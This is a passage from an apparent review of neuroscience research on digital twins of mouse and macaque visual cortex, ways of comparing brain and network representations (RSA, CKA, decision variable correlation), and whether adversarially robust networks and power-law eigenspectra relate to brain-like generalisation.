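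Predictions kept improving as data was added. For a model with 5 million parameters, given both the video and the recent activity, increasing the number of sessions from 8 to 323 raised its correlation with single responses from 0.25 to 0.32. These correlations are not corrected for noise, so even a perfect model would score well below 1. Making the model larger helped much less. Gains in predicting neurons nearly stopped at 80 million parameters, and the 300-million-parameter version was hardly better. On this evidence, the extra size of the project's billion-parameter models will add little until the recordings grow or become more varied.

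About forty times as many sessions brought a gain of 0.07, which is consistent with a core that improves slowly. Willeke and colleagues hope that still richer data could produce sudden new abilities, as they say happened with language models, but their curves have risen smoothly so far.

### A V4 model small enough to read

OmniMouse is a powerful predictor, but its makers say it is difficult to interpret. A twin with millions of parameters may just replace one incomprehensible system with another. In *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex*, Cowley, Stan and colleagues (2026) asked how small a twin can get before it stops predicting. They started from a model of macaque V4 with 60 million parameters and ended with models 5,000 times smaller and almost as accurate.

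*Compact deep neural network models of visual cortex* (Cowley, Stan and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of this work, describes the steps. The data came from 44 sessions with three monkeys, and each session included about 50 neurons and 2,000 images. The researchers passed the images through part of ResNet50, a standard object-recognition network, and trained a group of smaller networks to predict V4 responses from its features. The group's averaged predictions explained a median of 60% of the noise-corrected variance, compared with 45% for a plain weighted sum of ResNet50's features.

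A small network trained directly on the recordings explained only 11% of the variance because it overfitted. Cowley and colleagues instead used distillation, training a small five-layer network on the large model's predicted responses to 12 million images. They then repeatedly removed the filters that contributed least and retrained the network, until accuracy had dropped by 5%. The finished models had a median of 164 filters, few enough to print on one page, and explained 55% of the variance.

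The comparison is uneven because the large model predicts all the neurons, while each compact model predicts only one. To address this, the team built a single small model in which all the neurons shared the first three layers. Ten filters in each of those layers were enough to outperform ResNet50's features, and accuracy levelled off at around 50 filters per layer. The compact models for individual neurons also had similar early filters, but between the third and fourth layers nearly every model narrowed sharply to a few filters of its own. The variety among V4 neurons may therefore come from how they combine a common set of simple features. Small models also seem to work for V1. Du reports in *Towards a simplified model of primary visual cortex* that two convolutional layers suffice for mice and monkeys, and that such "minimodels" explain 70% of the variance.

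### Testing the model's favourite images on monkeys

Before taking a compact model apart, Cowley's group tested it on monkeys. They used the model to design images, starting from random noise and repeatedly adjusting the pixels to raise a neuron's predicted response. Adversarial examples can be made the same way, by raising a classifier's score for a label such as "microwave" instead. The resulting images looked like edges, curves, dots or textures, depending on the neuron. In later sessions, the group showed these images to two monkeys and recorded 78 V4 neurons. On average, the neurons fired about two and a half times as much as they did for ordinary photographs.

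Of 500,000 natural images, those the models ranked highest worked nearly as well as the synthetic images, producing 2.4 times the ordinary response. The synthetic images did better, as the models had predicted, but by a smaller margin than predicted. The models' predictions were less accurate for the synthetic images, which were the least like the images they had been trained on.

The team then made smaller changes, altering photographs by an average of 0.04 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The altered photographs still looked much like the originals, but changes designed to excite a neuron raised its firing by 84%, and changes designed to quiet it lowered its firing by 33%. If single V4 neurons in a monkey react this strongly to small, targeted changes, the animal's robustness probably doesn't come from individual V4 neurons being insensitive to them. It may come from how later areas combine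 signals from many neurons. The experiment doesn't settle this, because the researchers aimed each change at one neuron and did not ask the monkeys to identify anything.

### How one model neuron detects dots

One compact model responded best to a few small dots. To find out how, the researchers used ablation, setting one filter's weights to zero and checking whether the model still distinguished dots by size. Removing a certain filter in the fourth layer eliminated the preference. No single filter in the third layer was that important. About ten of its 54 filters mattered for size selectivity, and removing 40 others at once had little effect.

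The six most important of these filters explain most of the behaviour, though none of them detects dots on its own. Four of them detect curved corners, one for each corner of a dot. When the dot is small, their outputs overlap and add up to a strong signal. When the dot is large, the corners are too far apart for the outputs to overlap, and the other two filters, which respond negatively to long edges, reduce the total further. A tiny dot produces too little activity for a strong signal.

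This is a complete mechanism within the model, and few claims about V4 are so specific. Cowley's group confirmed that monkeys have V4 neurons that prefer dots, but nobody has shown that these neurons are wired this way, and the 2026 paper calls the result a testable hypothesis about the circuit. Detecting dots also does not explain robustness. Someone interested in robustness could use the same method to study an invariance, removing filters until the model's response begins to depend on something it used to ignore.

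### Describing neurons in words

Tracing filters by hand is slow. Lad, Franke and colleagues (*Letting the neural code speak*, 2026) automated a cruder kind of description, using twins of 438 V1 neurons and 205 V4 neurons in macaques. For each neuron, they ran 1.2 million photographs through the twin and kept the 15 that excited it most and the 15 that excited it least. Gemini 3.0 Pro, a vision-language model, described each picture in detail, then summarised what each set had in common. For instance, one V4 neuron preferred a prominent, high-contrast feature resembling an eye.

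The researchers tested each summary by having an image generator draw new pictures from it, then adjusting the pictures' position, size and angle to suit the neuron. In V4, the best new picture beat 95% of the photographs for 96.1% of the neurons. Random photographs adjusted in the same way did so for 8.8%. The summaries of what quiets a neuron worked for 97.6% of the V4 neurons tested but only 56.6% of those in V1, perhaps because ordinary language has few words for the exact angle or spacing of stripes.

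The descriptions recovered known properties, such as V1's preference for oriented edges, without guidance from neuroscience. They revealed no new kind of selectivity, but their agreement with earlier findings makes the method easier to trust in areas nobody has mapped. The success rates need careful interpretation, however, because the top 5% of 1.2 million photographs is 60,000 photographs. A new picture can therefore pass the test and still evoke a much weaker response than the 15 photographs that the description came from. The responses also came only from the twins, since no monkey saw the new pictures.

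The photographs came from ImageNet, and the captioning model, the image generator and the network inside the V4 twin had all learned from similar pictures. Lad and colleagues also worry that the models' results may agree for that reason rather than because they match the neuron's behaviour. Random photographs passed through the same twin score far lower, so the descriptions must contain some information specific to each neuron. It is unknown whether that information holds for pictures unlike those in ImageNet.

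### Good predictions from the wrong mechanism

Twins that predict the same neurons equally well can work differently inside. Lima, Beyeler and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction*, trained eight designs of twin on the same V1 recordings from three freely moving mice. They then froze each twin and trained a simple classifier on its internal activity to see what information was easy to extract. Two of the designs predicted neurons almost equally well, with correlations of 0.527 and 0.533. The classifier could identify which of eight angles a striped pattern had 78% of the time from the first twin's activity, but only 61% of the time from the second's. Researchers would therefore reach different conclusions about mouse V1 depending on which of these twins they took apart.

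The prediction score carries some information about how a twin works internally. Across the eight designs, the twins that predicted neurons better also tended to make angle and contrast easier to extract, with correlations of 0.79 and 0.88. But the score doesn't identify a single mechanism, because different mechanisms can fit the same data, just as a colour rule and a shape rule both fit training pictures of red circles and blue squares. The obvious remedy is to find images for which two twins predict different responses and show those to the animal.

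Binxu Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, proposes a similar but stricter test. A twin can predict responses almost perfectly while relying on spurious correlations, so he uses the twin to alter images so that they should drive a neuron to several specified levels of activity, then records whether the neuron reaches them. A twin that has learned only which images excite a neuron most could pass a test that uses those images but fail this one.

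Some twins also contain mechanisms that were not learned from brain data. Lad's V4 twin has a fixed core, taken from a ResNet50 that other researchers had adversarially trained to recognise objects, and only its readouts were trained on monkey recordings. If that twin resisted adversarial attacks, the most likely explanation would be the adversarial training. Taking it apart could show how a robust artificial network works, and perhaps why its features suit V4 so well, but it would be weak evidence about how monkeys achieve robustness.

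A twin is also least trustworthy on adversarial images. It is an artificial network, so it can have the usual weaknesses of one even if its FEVE on held-out photographs is high. Mineault's group says a bottleneck is the lack of recordings of neurons responding to adversarial images. They recommend recording these responses in a closed loop, where the twin's latest predictions determine which images the animal sees next, and training the twin on them.

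## Comparing the representations of brains and networks

Since a digital twin is trained on neural recordings, its responses should come to resemble them. Networks trained without brain data can also respond like neurons. If a network trained only to label photographs responds to pictures much as a monkey's neurons do, it may share part of the brain's solution, and researchers can ask what in its design or training produced the similarity.

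To compare a network with a brain, researchers show the same n pictures to the network and an animal and record the responses in two tables. The neural table Y has a row for each picture and a column for each neuron. The network's table X has the same rows, but a column for each unit in one layer. Nobody knows which unit should correspond to which neuron, and there are rarely equal numbers of each. There might be 100 neurons and 100,000 units. Several methods compare the tables despite these problems, and they can give different results for the same network.

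### Predicting neurons from units

In a common method, linear predictivity, researchers use the network as the fixed core of a digital twin and fit only the readout, here a plain weighted sum. Using most of the pictures, they find the weights B that minimise

‖Y − XB‖² + λ‖B‖².

The left-hand term is the prediction error. The other term penalises large weights, because a layer with more units than there are pictures could otherwise fit the recordings perfectly, including the noise. Researchers then predict the responses to the pictures they held back, correlate the predictions with the recordings for each neuron, correct for noise and average the results.

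In *Brain-Score*, Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues (2018) used predictions of this kind to rank object-recognition networks. They assumed that the networks that function most like the brain would also have the most brain-like mechanisms. One reason to doubt this is that Lima's twins of mouse V1 predicted neural activity almost equally well but differed internally.

### Comparing pairs of pictures

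Representational similarity analysis (RSA) avoids the matching problem by comparing responses to different pictures within each system. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) describe the procedure in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*. For every pair of pictures, researchers calculate how different the two activity patterns are, often as 1 minus the correlation between them. They do this for the brain and for the network, then check whether the two lists of distances agree.

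Suppose the pictures show a green lizard, a dog, a leaf and a car. Four pictures make six pairs, and the distances below are invented.

| Pair | Brain distance (rank) | Network distance (rank) | Rank difference squared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lizard, dog | 0.3 (1) | 0.5 (2) | 1 |
| Lizard, leaf | 0.8 (4) | 0.2 (1) | 9 |
| Lizard, car | 0.9 (5) | 1.1 (6) | 1 |
| Dog, leaf | 0.7 (3) | 0.6 (3) | 0 |
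| Dog, car | 1.0 (6) | 0.9 (5) | 1 |
| Leaf, car | 0.6 (2) | 0.8 (4) | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 16. With m = 6 pairs, Spearman's rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 × 16 / [m(m² − 1)] = 1 − 96/210 ≈ 0.54.

Most of the disagreement comes from the lizard and the leaf. The lizard is closest to the dog in the brain area but closest to the leaf in the network, presumably because the lizard and the leaf are both green. If the network separated them by 0.85 instead of 0.2, the correlation would rise to 0.89.

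Nili and colleagues recommend comparing the ranks of distances because measured distances, especially in fMRI, may not be proportional to the distances between the underlying neural patterns. For models that predict many equal distances, they prefer another rank correlation, Kendall's τ_A. Of the 15 possible comparisons between two of the six pairs, the brain and the network order 10 the same way and 5 the opposite way, so τ_A is (10 − 5)/15, or 0.33. The first rank correlation gave 0.54 for the same data, so RSA scores from different studies are comparable only if the researchers calculated them the same way.

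Six distances are far too few to support a conclusion. The toolbox paper's demonstration uses 92 images, which make 4,186 pairs. These pairs aren't independent, because each image occurs in 91 of them. Researchers can therefore test a correlation by shuffling the image labels many times and counting how often the shuffled data give a correlation at least as high.

In fMRI, the blood response to one picture overlaps with the response to the next, so researchers estimate each picture's pattern by regression before they compare patterns. Cai, Schuck and colleagues (2019), in *Representational structure or task structure?*, showed that this estimation can create similarities that the neural activity doesn't contain.

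### Centred kernel alignment

Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, works with similarities instead of distances. It starts from two n-by-n tables, K = XXᵀ for the network and L = YYᵀ for the brain. Each entry is the dot product of the patterns for two pictures, which is large when the same units are active for both. Multiplying each table on both sides by H = I − (1/n)11ᵀ removes the average pattern and gives K̄ = HKH and L̄ = HLH. Then

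CKA = tr(K̄L̄) / (‖K̄‖ ‖L̄‖),

where ‖K̄‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1. RSA with ranks uses only the order of the distances, but CKA uses the sizes of the similarities, so pictures that evoke unusually distinctive activity count for more.

CKA can be high even when two systems have nothing in common. If both systems have far more units than there are pictures, even random patterns of activity are nearly at right angles to one another. Every picture is then about equally unlike every other in both systems, so CKA approaches 1. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) addresses this bias, which is a particular problem in neuroscience because recording time limits the number of pictures.

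### How high a score can go

A correlation of 0.4 may be poor or nearly perfect, depending on the noise in the data. A noise ceiling estimates what a perfect model would score. For a single neuron, researchers can estimate it from responses to repeated showings of the same picture, as they do for FEVE. In RSA, they usually estimate it from the differences between participants. In *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream*, the lower bound comes from correlating each participant's distances with the average of all the other participants, and the upper bound from correlating them with the average of everyone, including that participant.

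If the bounds are 0.40 and 0.50, a model that scores 0.42 is as good as these data can show. It may still have faults, but *Statistical inference on representational geometries* points out that finding them would take more data.

Whether models have reached the ceiling can depend on the measure. In *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026), Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues normalised their scores by how well brains match one another. Models saturated the benchmark for linear predictivity but not for RSA.

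### What each measure ignores

The example of red and blue circles and squares shows how much linear predictivity and CKA can differ. Suppose a brain area responds only to shape, while in a network, colour accounts for 99% of the variance in activity and shape for 1%. Without noise, linear predictivity gives the network a perfect score, because a large weight on the shape signal makes up for its small size. CKA gives it 1/√(99² + 1²), or about 0.01.

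Both kinds of score are valid, but they measure different things. Linear predictivity tests whether a weighted sum of the network's activity can extract what the neurons encode. It ignores how strong that signal is in the network and what else the network represents. It's a sensible choice for someone looking for the core of a digital twin. RSA and CKA test whether the same distinctions dominate in the brain and the network. They ignore rotations of the activity, so they can't show whether individual units behave like individual neurons.

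RSA with ranks is safer than CKA when the measurement may distort distances. It also works when one side of the comparison consists of people's similarity judgements rather than recorded activity. CKA is convenient for comparing layers of artificial networks, where there is no measurement noise. None of these methods tests whether a system uses the information it represents.

### Comparing the evidence behind a choice

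In *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025) compare brains and networks using only the information that matters for a particular choice, such as whether a picture shows a car or a plane. They compress the activity to the 25 dimensions along which it varies most, then find the line through that space that best separates cars from planes. A picture's position along the line is its decision variable, which measures how strongly the activity favours "plane" over "car".

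They do this separately for a monkey and a network, then correlate the two sets of picture positions within each category. A high correlation means that the cars with the most plane-like activity in the monkey's brain also tend to have the most plane-like activity in the network. The score, called the decision variable correlation (DVC), is the average over all pairs of categories.

Noise would lower the score even for identical systems, so Qian and colleagues split the neurons (or units) of each system into two halves and divide:

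corrected DVC = r_cross / r_self.

Here r_cross is the geometric mean of the four correlations between a half of one system and a half of the other, and r_self is the geometric mean of the two correlations between halves of the same system. If one monkey's halves correlate at 0.64, the other's at 0.81, and halves from different monkeys at 0.36, then r_self is 0.72 and the corrected score is 0.36 / 0.72 = 0.5.

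Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of whether two observers make the same mistakes, is simpler than DVC but hard to interpret when one observer is much more accurate than the other. Qian's group shows that if their accuracies differ by d, kappa cannot exceed (1 − d)²/(1 + d²), which is 0.45 for a gap of 30 percentage points. DVC has no such limit, but it assumes that the brain reads out its evidence in the best linear way. The monkeys in this study were only looking at pictures, so nobody knows what evidence they would have used to choose.

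The recordings came from V4 and IT in two macaques, about 100 neurons in each, and covered 3,200 pictures of objects in eight categories. The decision variable correlation (DVC) was 0.57 between the two monkeys, but averaged 0.29 between the monkeys and 43 standard ImageNet networks. Networks that were better at ImageNet had lower DVC with the monkeys (a correlation of −0.70). By contrast, Brain-Score had earlier found that its scores rose with ImageNet accuracy before levelling off.

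Raw pixels, without any network, had a DVC of 0.15 with one monkey and 0.20 with the other. The pictures were computer-rendered objects pasted onto backgrounds, so simple silhouettes may explain part of every score.

### Finding which parts of a response a model recovers

A single score also doesn't show which aspects of the brain's response a model gets right. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with recovery profiles. A brain area's response to one picture can be represented as a point in a space with one axis for each voxel, the small volume that fMRI measures. Some directions in this space carry a repeatable signal, and others carry mostly noise.

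To find the repeatable ones, the researchers split the repeated showings of each picture into two halves and predict one half from the other. Over many random splits, some directions keep turning up in the predictions. Each such direction uⱼ gets a weight ωⱼ for how consistently it does so. The researchers then predict the same brain area from a model and note the set of directions its predictions span, which they write as a matrix Q whose columns are perpendicular and of length 1. The share of direction uⱼ that the model recovers is ‖Qᵀuⱼ‖², which is 1 if uⱼ lies entirely within the model's predictions and 0 if it is at right angles to them. The profile is the weighted average over the k most repeatable directions:

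coverage(k) = Σ ωⱼ‖Qᵀuⱼ‖² / Σ ωⱼ, summing from j = 1 to k.

If the strongest direction has a weight of 0.8 and the next has a weight of 0.2, a model that recovers all of the first and half of the second has a coverage of 1 at k = 1 and 0.9 at k = 2.

The reference for comparison is how well one person's brain predicts another's. Nakamura's group used fMRI data for areas V1 to V4 from eight people who had seen the same 515 photographs. Predictions from another person's brain had a coverage of 0.96 for the strongest direction and 0.87 over the top ten.

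The profiles distinguished models that prediction accuracy could not. In 29 comparisons, a trained network and an untrained one with random weights predicted a brain area almost equally well. In 23 of these, the two networks' profiles differed by more than those of nearly equal pairs of human brains usually do, and in 21 of those 23, the trained network recovered more. This is worrying for anyone who relies on accuracy alone, because an untrained network has learned nothing about images. The method needs repeated measurements, though, and doesn't reveal what the directions mean.

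### Are adversarially robust networks more brain-like?

Adversarial training makes a network ignore some changes that people also ignore, so it might bring the whole representation closer to the brain's. Qian's group and Nakamura's both tested this. In *Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP*, Bok, Waseda and colleagues (2026) tested it in the opposite direction, by training a linear decoder to predict a network's activity from fMRI. The network was either CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions, or one of four versions of CLIP that other researchers had made robust with two methods, FARE and TeCoA.

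| | Qian and colleagues | Nakamura and colleagues | Bok and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recordings | Neurons in V4 and IT, two macaques | fMRI of V1 to V4, eight people | fMRI of reliable voxels, four people |
| Pictures | Rendered objects on backgrounds | Natural photographs | Natural photographs |
| Part of the network | Last layer before the labels | Four stages, early to late | Final summary of the picture |
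| Measure | DVC | Recovery profile relative to other brains | RSA |
| Robust networks | 0.27 (average of nine) | 0.90 (one network) | 0.35 to 0.43 (four networks) |
| Other networks | 0.29 (average of 43) | 0.84 to 0.86 (three networks) | 0.29 (original CLIP) |

The difference Qian reports is small, as the standard networks vary by about 0.05 among themselves. The firmer conclusion is that adversarial training brought no improvement. Differences in accuracy don't seem to explain this, because the robust networks were mostly less accurate on ordinary pictures, and among standard networks lower accuracy went with a higher DVC.

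Nakamura's robust network came first only among four ResNet-50s trained in different ways. Two larger models, trained on web images and text without adversarial training, reached 0.93 and 0.92. The comparison is in an appendix, and the researchers warn against reading it as a definitive ranking.

Bok's evidence for an effect of robustness is stronger. With both methods, more intense adversarial training gave higher RSA scores, and CKA rose too, from 0.42 for the original CLIP to 0.48 for the best robust version. The decoders also became better at identifying which photograph a person had been looking at, and on one dataset the best robust version raised the share of correct first choices by 13% relative to the original. Similar gains appeared on a second fMRI dataset, whose test pictures showed kinds of objects that were not in the training set. But the study did not include a CLIP model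 fine-tuned in the same way on unaltered pictures, so some of the gain could come from the extra training. This is a particular concern for TeCoA, which uses text labels and had the highest RSA scores.

The choice of measure probably doesn't fully explain the disagreement. Qian's group also ran RSA on the monkey data, using standard networks, and the results tended to agree with DVC. RSA on category averages even reproduced the decline with ImageNet accuracy.

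The brain area may matter more. Nakamura and colleagues cite earlier work in which robust networks matched macaque V1 better, and their data cover areas only up to V4. Adversarial training could make a network's early processing more like the brain's without doing the same for the evidence it finally uses to tell a car from a plane. Coarse measurement may also contribute. A robust network gives less weight to fine detail, and fMRI blurs it, so the network and the fMRI data could agree more without the network's units becoming more like neurons.

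The two human studies are also not fully independent, because Nakamura's data and Bok's main results both come from the Natural Scenes Dataset. Running all the measures on the same robust networks and the same recordings, in monkeys and in people, would separate these explanations, but none of the three studies did that. The evidence so far suggests that robust networks fit human fMRI somewhat better, but the only one of the three studies that used single-neuron recordings found no gain in V4 and IT.

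Adversarial training makes networks more like each other. The DVC between robust networks with different architectures was 0.69, higher than between the two monkeys. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard, ANN-based brain models* (2025) reports a similar result for networks that predict human brain responses. Standard models predicted these responses equally well, but the small image changes that most altered one model's predictions were largely unrelated to those that most altered another's. These changes overlapped more between robust models. The paper's title describes the robust models' sensitivities as brain-like, but networks can also converge on a solution that isn't the brain's, as Qian's results show.

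### The same function with different representations

There is a more basic limit on these comparisons. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, proved that two networks can compute exactly the same function with very different representations. They studied two-layer linear networks, where an input x produces hidden activity h = W₁x and then an output W₂h. Take any invertible matrix Q, and replace W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹. The output is

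W₂Q⁻¹QW₁x = W₂W₁x,

the same as before, but the hidden activity is now Qh. The similarity between pictures i and j has changed from hᵢᵀhⱼ to hᵢᵀQᵀQhⱼ. Unless Q only rotates, reflects or uniformly rescales the activity, RSA and CKA can therefore report a difference between networks that behave identically. To show how much freedom this leaves, the researchers arranged the hidden activity for a set of items into the shape of an elephant without affecting the output.

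Conversely, changing only W₂ gives a network with the same hidden representation but a different function. Linear predictivity has the same problem. In the researchers' simulations, it depended more on how tightly two networks' weights were constrained than on whether the networks computed the same function.

The proof also bears on robustness. If random noise of variance σ² is added to each input value, the expected error grows by (σ²/2)‖W₂W₁‖². This depends only on the product W₂W₁, which Q doesn't change, so neither resistance to input noise nor good performance on new data favours one representation over another. Resistance to adversarial examples doesn't either, because two networks that give the same output for every input will fail on the same attacks. A network could in principle be as robust as a brain while representing everything differently.

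Noise in the weights adds an error that grows with ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖², where X now has a column for each input. The solutions that minimise this sum all have the same similarities between stimuli, which the task determines. Because synapses fluctuate, this noise may push brains towards such solutions. Braun and colleagues suggest that training methods that favour small weights may push artificial networks the same way, and that this could be why brains and networks so often have similar representations.

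The proofs cover only linear networks, but simulations of non-linear networks that recognised handwritten digits gave much the same results. Adding useless units or rescaling existing ones left the answers unchanged but made most networks more sensitive to noise in the weights. Real training may therefore avoid many of the stranger solutions. But similarity between a brain and a network would then partly reflect a shared tendency towards economical weights, so it would be weak evidence that they generalise in the same way.

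### Simple features dominate the comparison

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, describe a problem that arises in ordinary training. They trained a small network to report two features of its input: an easy one, which could be computed as a weighted sum of the inputs, and a hard, highly non-linear one. The network learned both perfectly. But in the layer just before the output, where both features were equally ready for use, the easy one explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%.

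RSA then gave misleading results. The network that computed both features looked very similar to networks that computed only the easy one and very different from networks that computed only the hard one. In another experiment, networks trained on several hard features resembled each other less than they resembled networks trained on easy features.

The gap arises partly because networks learn easy features first, and teaching the hard feature first narrowed it. The rest arises because networks can compute a hard feature in several ways. For example, a network that detects whether exactly one of two inputs is on can draw its intermediate boundaries in different ways. These produce patterns that no linear map can turn into one another, so two networks may compute the same thing but represent it differently.

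If brains have the same bias, a high similarity score may mostly reflect simple features that almost any visual system would learn. Lampinen's group suggests this as one reason why very different architectures match the brain about equally well. The features that make human vision robust could be among those that explain little variance, in which case both RSA and CKA would give them little weight.

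The bias also affects noise ceilings estimated by comparing people. Two brains might compute a hard feature in incompatible ways, and that part of their activity would then count as noise. A model could therefore reach the ceiling without computing something that every brain computes. Lampinen and colleagues point to recordings of people understanding language, in which people share a few dimensions of activity but most of each person's repeatable activity lies outside them.

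One could object that these differences are real properties of the system, not biases. Lampinen's group accepts that they are real, but says the bias that matters is in the conclusions researchers draw from them. The group also agrees that the strong features it found influence behaviour, so representational analysis still reveals part of how a system works. It doesn't rule out the more optimistic explanation that brains and networks are similar because efficient learning leaves few good solutions.

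Lampinen's group doubts that a better measure alone would solve the problem. A measure that ignored variance altogether would give noise as much weight as signal. DVC helps somewhat, because it looks for whatever separates two chosen categories, even if the signal is weak. But researchers must know which distinction to test, and compressing the activity to 25 dimensions could discard a weak feature before the comparison. Intervening on the activity has a similar weakness, since researchers usually intervene on features they have already found. The group therefore recommends describing a system's behaviour as completely as possible, over a wide range of conditions, and then looking for behaviour that the known features can't explain.

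## Measuring the geometry and dynamics that support generalisation

Similarity scores don't show which property of a system's activity helps it generalise, so neuroscientists also measure individual properties, such as how many dimensions the activity fills or whether neurons encode a distinction the same way in different situations. Researchers can measure these properties in both brains and artificial networks.

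A property that robust networks share may not contribute to their robustness. Adversarial training changes many properties of a network at once, and any of them could be responsible. A better test is to change the property deliberately and see whether generalisation changes too. This is much easier in an artificial network than in a brain.

### How quickly the variance falls off

When an animal sees an image, the firing rates of N recorded neurons define a point in an N-dimensional space, and many images give a cloud of points. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which the cloud varies most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variance, and so on. The variances along these directions, λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ …, form the eigenspectrum. If it follows a power law, λₙ is proportional to n^(−α). The larger the exponent α, the more the variance is concentrated in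 the first few dimensions.

In *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* (2019), Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues recorded about 10,000 neurons in mouse V1 while the mice saw large sets of images, including 2,800 photographs. The variance of the components followed a power law with an exponent of about 1, so the 100th component had about a hundredth of the variance of the first. Natural images also have a power-law spectrum, and *Learning reshapes power-law anisotropy in internal representations* (2026) reports that networks with random weights pass on their input's exponent almost unchanged. But the power law in V1 persisted when Stringer's group removed the power-law spectrum from the images, so V1 doesn't simply inherit it from its input.

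The same researchers proved that, for images that vary along d independent dimensions, a code can be smooth only if the exponent is above 1 + 2/d. In a smooth code, a tiny change to the image causes only a tiny change in the activity.

The reason is roughly as follows. Later components encode finer differences between images, so one can picture them as waves of rising frequency across the space of images. In d dimensions there are about k^d waves with a frequency up to k, which gives the nth component a frequency of about n^(1/d). A small change to the image alters each component in proportion to its frequency, so the squared change in the whole population is proportional to

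Σ n^(2/d) λₙ = Σ n^(2/d − α).

This sum stays finite only if α − 2/d is greater than 1. For d = 8, α must exceed 1 + 2/8 = 1.25. With α = 1.5, the terms are n^(−1.25) and the sum approaches about 4.6 as components are added. With α = 1.1, the terms are n^(−0.85) and the sum grows without limit, so an imperceptible change to the image could in principle transform the activity, which would be a neural version of an adversarial example.

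Natural images vary along so many dimensions that the limit is close to 1. V1 therefore seemed to use nearly as many dimensions as a smooth code allows, which would let it encode a lot of detail while staying robust. Pospisil and Pillow (2025), in *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex*, dispute this. Using new methods for estimating the spectrum from noisy data, they found a broken power law, with one exponent for the early components and another for the rest. *The cortical critical power law balances energy and information* gives these exponents as about 0.5 for the first ten components and about 1.2 after that.

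Smoothness depends on the late components, and an exponent of 1.2 is high enough for smoothness at any d above 10. The reanalysis therefore makes V1 look smoother than before, but undermines the idea that V1 sits right at the limit. It is also useful for digital twins, because models of V1 predicted the dominant components more than 25% better than they predicted single neurons.

Robust artificial networks differ from standard ones in the direction the theory predicts. Kong, Margalit and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum*, found an exponent near 1 in macaque V1 too, though from only 166 neurons. In two object-recognition networks, the adversarially trained versions had slightly higher exponents than the standard versions, though still well below 1, and fewer units that preferred very fine stripes.

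Two other papers report similar correlations. *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning* (2025) links the weak robustness of ordinarily trained networks to late components that decay too slowly. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) examines the spectrum of the images that a network accepts as one category, instead of the spectrum of its activity. For standard networks, these images vary about equally in all directions, but for more robust networks they vary less evenly, as natural photographs do.

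Nassar, Sokol and colleagues (2020), in *On 1/n neural representation and robustness*, went further and imposed the spectrum on networks that classified handwritten digits. From the tenth component on, they set a target γₙ that falls off as 1/n and added a penalty for each component,

(λₙ/γₙ − 1)² + max(0, λₙ/γₙ − 1).

The right-hand term increases the penalty for slow decay. A component with 50% too much variance incurs a penalty of 0.75, compared with 0.25 for one with 50% too little.

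A network with one hidden layer became much more robust to two standard attacks without training on adversarial images. In deeper networks, the result depended on where the researchers applied the penalty. Applying it only to the last hidden layer helped a convolutional network but not a fully connected one, while applying it to every layer helped both. Flattening the spectrum of a middle layer in the fully connected network made the network less robust, and a 1/n spectrum in the last layer did not restore the lost robustness.

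So changing the spectrum changes robustness, at least on a very simple dataset, but the exponent may not be what matters. Nassar's group also trained networks with a penalty on the loss's sensitivity to small changes in the input. These networks resisted attacks better, and their spectra did not follow 1/n. The spectral penalty also spread the one-layer network's activity over many more dimensions, whereas Kong's robust networks used fewer dimensions than standard ones. A theory that predicts harm only from slow decay doesn't explain why spreading the variance out should help.

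### Carrying a distinction over to a new context

The eigenspectrum doesn't show what the dimensions encode. To recognise a pink elephant, it helps to represent "pink" the same way for elephants as for flowers. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) measured this in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* by training a linear decoder to read a variable from neural activity in some conditions and testing it in others. They call its accuracy on this test cross-condition generalisation performance (CCGP). Ordinary decoding is an easier test, because the decoder trains on some trials from every condition.

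Suppose neurons A, B and C carry information about whether a reward is coming. We train a decoder to predict the reward from their firing rates in context 1, then test it in context 2. The firing rates below are invented.

| Context | Reward | Parallel code (A, B, C) | Non-parallel code (A, B, C) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | No | 4, 2, 5 | 4, 2, 5 |
| 1 | Yes | 8, 4, 5 | 8, 4, 5 |
| 2 | No | 2, 6, 5 | 2, 6, 2 |
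| 2 | Yes | 6, 8, 5 | 2, 6, 8 |

In context 1, the decoder learns to output "reward" when 2A + B is above 15. In context 2 of the parallel code, 2A + B is 10 without a reward and 20 with one, so the decoder is right both times. In context 2 of the non-parallel code, 2A + B is 10 both times, so the decoder is right only half the time, which is chance. The non-parallel code still contains information about reward, because a decoder trained on all four conditions could output "reward" when 2A + B + 2C is above 23.

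The parallelism score measures the geometry directly, as the cosine of the angle between the steps from "no reward" to "reward" in the two contexts. In the parallel code both steps are (4, 2, 0), so the score is 1. In the other code the steps are (4, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 6), which are at right angles, so the score is 0. A high score usually goes with high CCGP. An exception would occur if changing context also raised 2A + B by 20, because every condition in context 2 would then be above the threshold, while the score would still be 1.

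Bernardi's group tested two monkeys on four images. In each context, the correct response to an image was either to release a button or to keep holding it, and a correct response brought either a reward or nothing. After 50 to 70 trials, the context switched without warning, which changed the rules for all four images. Once the monkeys had experienced the new rules for at least one image, they performed above chance on images they had not yet seen since the switch, so they must have inferred that the context had changed.

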